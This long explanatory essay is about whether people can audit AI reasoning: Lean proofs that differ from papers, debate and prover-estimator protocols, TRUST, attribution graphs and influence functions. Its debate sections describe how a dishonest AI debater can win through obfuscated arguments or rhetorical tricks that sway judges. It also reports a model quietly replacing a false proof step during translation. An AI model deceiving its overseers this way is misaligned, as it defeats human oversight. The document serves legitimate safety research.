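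An independent group of mathematicians that had advised OpenAI called the release the beginning, not the completion, of human understanding of the work, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. OpenAI promised to explain future results better and to pay for workshops on those already published. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes a broader criticism from a few weeks earlier, when more than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. If that purpose is understanding, a checked proof that nobody can follow achieves only part of it.

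### When the checked proof differs from the written one

A Lean proof may also fail to match the text that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It published a paper and a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two and found that they did not contain the same argument.

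In one example, the researchers gave ChatGPT the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, along with a false proof of it. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the written proof would have approved a false proof.

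In the Navier-Stokes paper, one lemma (an intermediate result) limits the size of a quantity using four additional derivatives (rates of change) of another quantity. The corresponding Lean result needs five, a stronger assumption that makes the result weaker. The final theorem can still be correct, but a mathematician who borrowed the lemma from the paper would rely on a claim that Lean had not checked. When the researchers asked a version of GPT-6 Astra to compare the two, it found the same mismatch in less than four minutes. Language models may help find such differences, although somebody still has to confirm them.

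Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen says he thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing, which a faithful translation would require. That theorem covers all possible texts, so a careful comparison may still work for a particular paper.

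### Premises, specifications and missing facts

Even a perfect match between text and code would leave the premises unchecked. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), another paper on fluid flow, has a Lean proof for every implication in its argument. But its Lean code deals only with sequences of numbers and functions of time. The facts about fluids are assumptions taken from earlier research, as the paper states. A reader who saw only the words "verified in Lean" might think that Lean had checked those facts too.

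Most premises in mathematics are definitions or proven theorems, but the drug program's premises are claims about the world, such as that Mrs Lund takes warfarin. If she stopped taking warfarin and her record wasn't updated, a checker would still approve the verdict on ibuprofen. Contradictory records are worse, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction in classical logic. A checker could then correctly approve a proof that any drug was safe for her.

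A checker can help with part of the problem of default rules. Suppose the program calls ibuprofen safe for Mr Berg because it found no recorded interaction. The claim that no interaction follows from ten million facts resembles the claim that no successful colouring exists. A program could write out a proof covering every rule that might have produced an interaction, and a checker could go through it however long it was. The auditor would then not have to trust the search. But the proof could not show that the record included every drug Mr Berg takes.

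The specification, which states what the proof has to establish, also needs human judgement. When SNOMED CT's reasoner classified the amputation of a finger as an amputation of the arm, its logic was correct, because the definitions implied that result. For the triples problem, 19 lines of code captured the whole question. "Safe for this patient" is much harder to define, since doctors may disagree about how much bleeding is acceptable in exchange for pain relief. Readers can also easily miss a gap in a specification. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, people often approved specifications that allowed their team to lose.

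### Guarantees about the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending machine-checked reasoning from mathematics to what AI systems do. In its framework, a world model describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the most ambitious version, the evidence is a formal proof that a small program can check.

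In a program that sets warfarin doses, for example, the world model would describe how dose, diet, kidney function and other drugs affect clotting. The specification might require the chance of a serious bleed within a year to stay below 1 in 1,000. An AI system that nobody understands could propose the doses and write the proof, because the checker would catch any false step. The auditor would have to examine the model and the specification, but not the AI system.

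The guarantee is only as good as the model. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 5% chance that the model omits something important. In the worst case, every patient would bleed if it did. The proof then supports only this limit:

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051.

The actual risk may be far lower than 5.1%, but the proof cannot show that. Supporters of the approach can reply that a cautiously built model would use ranges instead of single values, so the guarantee would hold for many possible patients. The hospital could also monitor the model and hand control back to a doctor when its predictions start to fail.

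*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) makes a related proposal for a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world from data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could act as a safeguard for other AI systems by estimating how likely their proposed actions are to cause harm and blocking those with too high an estimate. The proposal depends on accurate probabilities more than on formal proof. The estimates should improve with more computing power, but an individual answer would not come with a certificate that a small program could check.

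Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questions where the world model would come from. A capable system needs an enormous amount of ordinary knowledge, such as the usual colour of tyres. People can type it in, as Cycorp did, but that takes a huge amount of work and may never cover enough. A learning algorithm can instead infer it from data, and Byrnes thinks only this method is likely to produce very powerful AI. But the algorithm would probably learn a vast collection of unlabelled regularities, such as "when patterns 31 and 58 are active together, pattern 207 becomes slightly more likely".

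A proof checker could handle millions of steps like that one and confirm that the system had combined the patterns correctly. But a person couldn't tell whether the statement about pattern 207 was true, because nobody would know what it referred to. Byrnes allows that such a system might be easier to explain than current AI, roughly as people can explain their decisions without describing their neurons. Labelling would also be easier if very different kinds of mind tend to arrive at the same basic concepts.

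Defenders of these proposals could reply that a warfarin program doesn't need to know about tyres, so people could write and review a model for that one task. This seems reasonable for narrow uses, but a general assistant has no such boundary. Defenders could also suggest that AI systems draft a large model in a readable formal language for people to review. That would save most of the writing, but reviewing as many assertions as Cyc contains would still take 208 person-years at a minute each. The reviewers would also need to know that the draft matched what the system had learned, and the Navier-Stokes case shows how a fluent translation can differ from its source.

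Bengio and colleagues' approach suggests instead building the model from statements that already have a meaning in ordinary language. The model could then assign a probability to "Warfarin raises the risk of bleeding", and a doctor could dispute it. It is hard to ensure that the probability really refers to the statement. McDermott's warning about suggestive names applies, because a variable labelled "bleeding risk" might in practice measure how often doctors order blood tests.

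People can also test a model without understanding its parts. A hospital could compare predicted and actual bleeding rates for thousands of patients, even if every variable inside the model were labeled only with a number. Good results would justify some confidence in the model for similar patients, but much less for someone who takes a combination of drugs that the hospital has never seen.

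## Can a person check a long argument by examining small parts of it?

A hospital can test a model's results by comparing predicted and actual bleeding rates. It could also test the facts behind those results by picking some at random and comparing them with patients' records and pharmacology textbooks. Proof checkers don't test whether premises are true, so people have to do this work. Reading ten million facts would take about 83 person-years, so the value of this method depends on how much people can learn from a small sample.

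### Sampling the store

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen facts, which takes five hours at a minute each, and finds no errors. If 1% of the facts in the store were wrong, the probability of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The size of the store makes almost no difference to this limit, but in a store of ten million facts, 1% would be 100,000 errors. Lowering the limit to one error in 10,000 facts would take a sample of about 30,000 facts with no errors, or 500 hours of work, and up to 1,000 errors could remain in the store.

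An error rate of 1% is low enough for some conclusions. If a hospital calculates what share of a million past patients bled, and 1% of the records are wrong, the result is off by at most one percentage point.

A chain that needs all its premises is much more fragile. As with Cyc's default rules, if each of 100 independent premises has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. With 1,000 premises, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004. The store could pass the auditor's test even though a conclusion that draws on 1,000 of its facts would almost certainly depend on a false one. The conclusion might still be true, but the chain would not be a good reason to believe it.

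To be fairly sure that all 1,000 premises are correct by sampling the store, the auditor would need to show that fewer than one fact in 20,000 is wrong. That takes about 60,000 checks that find no errors, or 1,000 hours. Checking the 1,000 premises themselves takes 17 hours, so to audit a single verdict, the auditor should read the support set instead of sampling the store.

Sampling has two other weaknesses. Errors often cluster, for instance when a bot imports a faulty list, so one chain may contain no errors and another dozens. Random sampling also gives every fact the same chance of being checked, regardless of its importance. If the store includes 1,000 general rules, a sample of 300 entries has only about a 3% chance of containing any of them, although a mistake in one rule could affect thousands of patients.

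Checking a small random sample of steps works poorly when a single mistake can invalidate a long argument, because the sample will probably miss it. If an argument has a million steps and one is wrong, checking 300 at random has a 0.03% chance of finding the error.

### Rewriting a proof so that errors spread

In the 1990s, computer scientists got around this problem by showing how to rewrite a proof so that a mistake in one place affects the whole text and a few random checks are likely to expose it. They call the result a probabilistically checkable proof.

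A simplified example shows how an error can spread. Suppose a proof is written as 1,000 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree 999 or less passes through all of them, and the prover writes down its values at a million points, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. Changing any of the original numbers produces a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than 999 points, so the new list of a million values differs from the old one in at least 99.9% of places.

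The real construction is more complicated because the checker has no correct list to compare with. It has to test whether the values fit a single polynomial and whether the proof obeys the rules, again by looking at only a few places. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a version in which the checker reads only three randomly chosen bits. Each such check has a fixed chance of catching a false proof, however long the proof is. If that chance were 10%, fifty independent checks would all miss a false proof about once in 200 attempts.

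The method needs a formal statement because it rewrites the rules of inference as equations. No one can write an equation for "this study has a serious flaw", which takes human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems in this field are false for computations that consult a black box, meaning a source of answers, such as human judgement, whose workings the proof cannot describe. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends some related methods to such computations, using a single prover. Even with a fully formal proof, a doctor would learn nothing about the patient from the three bits.

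### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. The method depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than lying successfully.

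The year-long forecast of Mrs Lund's blood levels shows how a debate can shorten an argument. The forecast contains 8,760 hourly calculations. Suppose Alice reports a wrong level for the end of the year:

1. Alice also has to state the level halfway through, after 4,380 hours.
2. If that level is wrong, Bob challenges the first half. If it is right, the mistake must be in the second half, and he challenges that.
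3. Alice states the level at the middle of the half he chose, and they repeat the process.

After 14 rounds, they disagree about a single hour, and a pharmacist can check that calculation by hand. A million steps would take 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The pharmacist never sees most of the forecast, but each answer commits Alice to a claim about a shorter period, so she can't avoid the check by changing her story.

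Debate also suits default rules. If Alice says ibuprofen is safe for Mr Berg, Bob can win by naming one interaction in the record, and the judge can look it up. If Bob has a strong incentive to find an interaction and fails, that is some evidence that none is recorded, and the evidence is stronger the better Bob is at searching.

Irving and colleagues proved that, in a debate with perfect play on both sides, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if it takes an enormous number of steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of the debate such a judge would have to read. One debater, Alice, writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the other, Bob, gives the location of one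 that he says is wrong. The judge reads the location, the disputed result and its two inputs. For a million operations, this takes 23 bits, 20 for the location and 3 for the result and inputs.

These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a precisely defined question. Irving and colleagues listed several ways in which real debates could fall short:

- **Unfamiliar concepts.** In a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, the last step may be a simple inference full of words the judge has never seen. People may be bad at checking such inferences.
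- **Prior beliefs.** Judges may reject a sound argument because they dislike its conclusion.
- **Chance.** If each step of a forecast includes some randomness, a dishonest debater could choose a plausible value every time and still reach a wildly improbable result. Bob would have no single step to challenge.
- **Combined evidence.** Debate follows one line of argument, but many conclusions depend on weighing several together.

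A person can check a simple sum by examining small parts of it. If Alice says that a thousand weak facts add 5 to the log-odds of a claim, Bob can challenge the subtotal for half of the facts, then for half of those, and reach a single fact in ten rounds. But if many of the facts are copies of the same few reports, Bob has to challenge Alice's assumption that they are independent.

In the 2018 paper's only formal experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two other programs argued for different digits and each revealed three pixels, the one arguing for the correct digit won 88.9% of the time. The program arguing for the wrong digit had to name that digit at the start, and it won considerably more often without this restriction.

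### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate by halving works only if Bob knows which half contains the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that he often doesn't. They ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges, and changed the rules whenever they found a way to cheat. For example, a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. Their remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement, so that the opponent could question the copy, which would not know how the debate had continued.

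They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that such an argument has a wrong conclusion and so must contain a flaw, but neither can find it. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. If the debate follows a randomly chosen step, it will end at a true statement 999 times out of 1,000, and in those cases the dishonest debater will win.

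Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to keep identifying the false one as the ranges narrow.

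A judge might see through this trick, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is far harder than checking the test. The physics arguments were harder to expose. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if the answer were wrong. The debater then supports that claim the same way, and so on. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false, as long as each sounds like something an honest expert might say.

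Honest arguments can look much the same, because they may also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there is a mistake without being able to point to it. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater thinks is probably sound and the other thinks probably isn't. Barnes and Christiano concluded that such a debate can be trusted only when random checks would be enough, either because the argument is small or because it would survive several mistakes, which is close to the limit on sampling.

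Their conclusion leaves out much of what experts know. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% sure of an answer, but no argument that a layperson could check step by step. Clancey met the same difficulty when he asked physicians to justify MYCIN's rules.

### Two protocols for debaters with limited computing power

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob goes through every step and can predict whether a person would accept it, so he doesn't have to guess which half of the argument contains the mistake. If he objects to a step, the judge examines only that one. An argument with a million steps may therefore require a million predictions from Bob, but the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is.

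Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would agree that the study has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to her estimate.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. Both systems must predict human judgements accurately, and small changes in those judgements must have little effect on the final answer. The number of judgements is fixed but can be very large. If the probability of the final answer never changes by more than the judgements do, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Those constants make the proof work, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer ratings. The requirement to write everything out is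 harder to relax, because some conclusions may have no written argument that people could check, even in principle.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shortcut but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, divides her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. At the end, a person judges a claim small enough to check. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she gets a reward that grows with the size of the error.

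A small calculation shows why hiding a flaw no longer pays. Suppose Alice makes four claims, of which exactly one is false, and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true, while still maintaining that they cannot all be true. Alice picks one at random and says that 75% is too low. If the claim is true, she gains 0.25, and if it is false, she loses 0.75. Her average gain is

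0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

Bob only needs to be honest about his uncertainty, even if he cannot find the flaw. But he could also defeat a sound argument by expressing doubt about many of its claims. The protocol therefore guarantees success for an honest Alice only if she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion.

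More exactly, an argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the question is whether most of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so *ρ* is 4. For a chain that needs all of its 1,000 premises, *ρ* is 1,000, because a different premise could fail each time. Prover-estimator debate is therefore best suited to arguments with much more evidence than they need. It tends to reject fragile arguments even when they are correct, which is inconvenient but safer than accepting false ones.

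The protocol also has practical drawbacks. Bob's computing time grows as 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of claims at each division, which is a factor of 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. With *ρ* = 4 and ten levels of division, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only about one four-millionth of the largest possible reward in the final round, which might be hard to detect in training. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and fixed the error.

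### Dividing the work among many people

Debate tests arguments, but much of what AI systems know comes from patterns in data. Barnes and Christiano mentioned an idea called "learning the prior" as a possible way to check such knowledge, and Beth Barnes described it in 2021 under the name imitative generalisation. Instead of trusting a network's predictions directly, researchers would search for a set of written notes that helps people make good predictions themselves. The best notes, *z*, are those with the highest value of

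log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *z*).

The first term measures how plausible people find the notes before they look at the data. The second measures how well people using the notes predict the known outcomes *yᵢ* from the cases *xᵢ*.

Suppose one set of notes includes the claim that warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, and another includes the claim that patients with Tuesday appointments bleed more. The hospital's data might happen to be 20 times as probable under the second set as under the first. If doctors consider the second set 1,000 times less plausible, the first is still 50 times as probable overall. People would then use the more probable set to judge new patients, including patients unlike those in the data, and a network could learn to imitate their judgements.

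The notes might run to millions of statements, so many people would have to share the work. Ten thousand doctors could judge ten million statements in about 17 hours each. But two statements can seem plausible separately and still contradict each other, and the doctors who approved them might never discover the conflict. Debate could help find such conflicts, although obfuscated arguments might then become a problem again. It is also uncertain whether everything a network has learned can be written in a form people can use.

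*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits the checking of a language model's written reasoning among auditors. Another language model divides the text into a graph with five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations. The system sends arithmetic to ordinary programs, simpler judgements to language models and difficult ones to people. Several auditors vote on each segment without seeing each other's votes, and the system records the results in a public ledger. Each auditor sees only a few segments, partly to prevent anyone from copying the model's full reasoning.

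On 200 examples with known errors, TRUST was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among language models. When the researchers reversed a fifth of the votes to imitate dishonest auditors, TRUST's accuracy fell to 63.4% and the majority vote's to 61.4%. In a different test, which measured whether models favour their own reasoning, TRUST scored 34.1%. One model working alone scored 60.9%, but it strongly favoured its own work.

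TRUST's mathematical guarantee covers a weighted share of the segments. If the threshold were 90% and all segments counted equally, an argument with 1,000 segments could pass with 100 of them rejected. This might be acceptable if the argument has more evidence than it needs, but not if it depends on every step. Splitting the text can also hide a contradiction between segments that different auditors check, unless the model that drew the graph linked those segments.

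### Experiments with human judges

The newest experiment, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), tested whether style can sway a human judge. The researchers used language models to write 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, the researchers altered one side's speeches with a rhetorical technique, such as adding length or jargon. Each of the 369 participants in the analysis read one debate, but not the original story, and chose a culprit.

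On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points). If judges would otherwise choose correctly 70% of the time, a shift of that size would lower their accuracy to about 61% when only the dishonest side used a technique, and raise it to about 79% when only the honest side did. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one technique.

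Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. But a system trained for a long time to win debates might discover more effective techniques. They also cite earlier studies in which debate helped judges who lacked expertise or information. Their result is consistent with those studies, because a judge can benefit from a debate and still be open to manipulation.

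The human part of the TRUST study was much smaller, with fifteen doctoral students in computer science checking language models' solutions to ten school-level maths problems. The researchers used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. People working without the system scored 0.77, and the combination of people, language models and programs scored 0.89. The score fell to 0.40 when the researchers cut the solutions at random or into fixed lengths instead of following the structure of the reasoning. With only ten problems, a few verdicts could account for much of the difference.

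In the earliest trials, Irving and colleagues played an informal game in which two people argued about a photograph of a cat or a dog that they could see but the judge could not. Each debater could reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won, because a lie about a green eye soon conflicted with the colours around it, and a single pixel could then settle the dispute. Judges could rarely settle the physics debates of 2020 so easily. Even after the debaters had broken an argument into dozens of claims, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to decide in favour of the honest side, a standard that Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too high.

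## Can an answer from a neural network be traced to the facts behind it?

A language model may give an answer without an argument, whereas in a debate Alice has to state hers before Bob can attack it. If a doctor gets only the answer that ibuprofen is unsafe for Mrs Lund, an auditor has no chain of reasoning to follow and must find another way to work out which facts are behind the answer. Researchers have tried looking inside the network while it answers, searching the text it was trained on, and having it write out the facts it has learned.

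### Why there are no entries to look up

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. These numbers pass through many layers, each of which combines them using its parameters. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, and the model does not look up a statement at any step.

Each batch of training text slightly changes a huge number of parameters, so many parameters together store a fact about warfarin, and each of them also helps to store other facts. Even a date of birth within the last century takes about 15 bits, which is more than one parameter could hold at the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

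The network's neurons are not much easier to read. A neuron is a unit that responds more or less strongly to each input, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely cause, called superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

### Dictionaries with millions of features

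A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a separate network that takes the activity at one point in the model, a list of numbers *x*, and converts it into a much longer list *f* in which nearly every number is zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*, which gives an approximation *x̂*. Training makes this total as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ |*fᵢ*|.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Each entry in *f* is a feature, and the full set of features is called a dictionary. When the method works, a pattern across thousands of neurons becomes a short list of active features, such as "Texas" and "capital cities".

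Early dictionaries had a few thousand features. By March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had trained dictionaries of up to 30 million features for the company's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a relative of the autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates part of the model's calculation instead of describing its state at one point. In the largest dictionary, an average of about 235 features were active per token, and the imitation still had an error of about 22%.

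Reading 30 million features at a minute each would take 250 person-years, somewhat longer than reading Cyc. Most of the features are irrelevant to any particular answer, so the researchers trace one answer at a time.

### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph shows which of a model's features affected which others as the model produced one output token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made one for an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "Austin".

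To make such a graph, the researchers run the prompt with features standing in for the model's neurons. The features never reproduce the model exactly, so the researchers add a correction wherever the two differ. These corrections, called error nodes, make the final output match, but nobody can interpret them. A program then calculates how much each feature *s* contributed to each later feature *t*:

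contribution = *aₛ* × *w*,

where *aₛ* is the activity of *s*, and *w* is the strength of its connection to *t* on that prompt. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the program removes the parts that had little effect on the answer. Finally, people group the remaining features by meaning, for instance by putting several features about Texas together.

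The Dallas graph contains a recognisable chain. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that push the model towards naming a capital city. Both sets of features together activate features for saying "Austin". This chain reflects the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. But the graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that doesn't pass through "Texas". A truth maintenance system would store the two routes as separate justifications, each sufficient for the conclusion, whereas in the network their effects add up and neither has to be sufficient by itself.

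The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

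These tests are good evidence that the model used the chain, but they don't show that the chain's premises are true. A model that had wrongly learned that Houston was the capital of Texas would probably produce a graph of much the same shape. The graph includes no sources, so the auditor has to know the capital of Texas or look it up.

### What the graphs leave out

The Dallas prompt was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful case studies captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

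Some of the loss comes from pruning. With the usual settings, Ameisen and colleagues could remove nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. One graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that error nodes contributed nothing. Cutting it to 27 nodes, few enough to take in at a glance, reduced the score to 0.58. A typical pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

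The stand-in also reproduces the model imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest transcoder for a smaller research model without any corrections, on tokens that the model had predicted correctly but without great confidence. The stand-in chose the same token about half the time. Corrections make its output match the model's but don't explain the difference. When the researchers gave Claude a request for malicious software in garbled spelling, almost all the nodes for the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

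The original graphs also didn't explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on. When asked which of three options was the year the Second World War ended, Claude chose "(B) 1945". The graph showed that Claude answered "B" because it had internally marked that option as correct, but not how it had identified the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later described a way to add attention to the graphs.

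Absences make answers hard to trace here too, as they do with the drug program's default rules. Claude appears to say by default that it cannot answer. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress this default. A model may therefore invent an answer because it recognises a name but lacks the fact. To explain the invention, an auditor needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graphs normally include only active features. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This comparison works when the auditor already suspects what is missing.

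Reading a graph also takes time. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can sometimes spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Each graph explains only one token. If a hospital asked 500 questions a day and wanted just one graph per answer, it would need 500 to 1,000 hours of expert reading a day.

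At present, accuracy limits the method more than the amount of reading does, because extra readers would not help with the three-quarters of prompts for which the method gave no satisfying account. Improving accuracy may also add to the reading, because a larger dictionary leaves less unexplained but its features tend to be narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Someone looking for the feature that produces "during" would have to find many features and group them by hand.

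### Who labels the features?

Features come without names, so a person labels one by reading passages in which it is active and looking for what they have in common. Nobody can do this for 30 million features, so researchers have language models propose labels. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from these labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

Automated labelling shifts part of the problem to another model, whose reasoning is no easier to audit, but the labels can be tested. If a feature is labelled "Texas", a program can use the label to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and a person can check how often the predictions are right. The auditor then relies on a measured error rate instead of the labelling model's judgement. However, a label can pass this test and still be too vague, and McDermott's warning about suggestive names applies to every label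 on a graph.

People make mistakes with labels too, even in arithmetic. One feature in Claude was active for sums such as 36 + 59, in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Researchers at first labeled it "the answer ends in 5", based on examples of text, but the feature is not active for 7 + 8, which also ends in 5. They caught the mistake by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and seeing exactly when the feature was active. The same check isn't possible for a label such as "raised risk of bleeding", because there is no complete list of cases to run.

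### Networks that are easier to read

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights (the parameters that connect one unit to another) fixed at zero, so that each unit has few connections to follow. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, which suggests that the network relied on those parts for the task.

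A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could make sense of a substantial share of a sparse model's non-zero weights one at a time, a far larger share than in ordinary models. That brings a network somewhat closer to having entries that someone could read.

However, the evidence comes from simple tasks, and an auditor has to examine the model a hospital uses. The 2025 paper therefore also describes training sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the internal states of the two. An auditor could study the sparse model and apply the explanation to the ordinary one, but would have to trust the bridges to translate accurately.

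In the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look for the part of a model's activity that it is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how each pattern of activity affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The lens describes each pattern by the words it tends to lead to. This is meant to save the reader time, since nobody has to write a label.

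Gurnee and colleagues present evidence that these patterns carry the intermediate steps when a model reasons silently. For the Dallas question, an auditor would hope to see "Texas" without having to read a graph. But most of the model's processing happens outside these patterns. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" has no intermediate concept, so an auditor who relied on the lens alone would probably miss it.

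### Tracing an answer to training documents

Features describe what the model did with a question, but an auditor may care more about where the model learned the answer, because the auditor can check a document against other documents. The natural definition of a document's contribution is how much the answer would have changed if the model had been trained without it.

For a very simple model, the influence of each fact is easy to calculate. Suppose a program estimates the risk of bleeding as the share of 1,000 patients who bled. If 50 bled, its estimate is 5%. Without one of the patients who bled, the estimate would be 49/999, or about 4.905%. Without one of the patients who did not bleed, it would be 50/999, or about 5.005%. A patient who bled therefore has 19 times as much influence on the result as one who did not.

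Doing the same for a language model would mean training it again without each document in turn, which nobody can afford. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence ≈ *a*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *d*.

Here *d* is the direction in which moving the parameters makes the document more probable, and *a* is the direction that makes the answer more probable. The matrix *H* measures how much less probable the rest of the training data becomes as the parameters move in each direction. A document scores highly if learning it would move the parameters in the same direction as learning the answer, without making the other documents much less probable.

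The matrix has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has continued until no small change to the parameters would improve the fit, which is rarely true of a large network. The scores are estimates, and properly confirming one would require retraining the model, which the method is meant to avoid.

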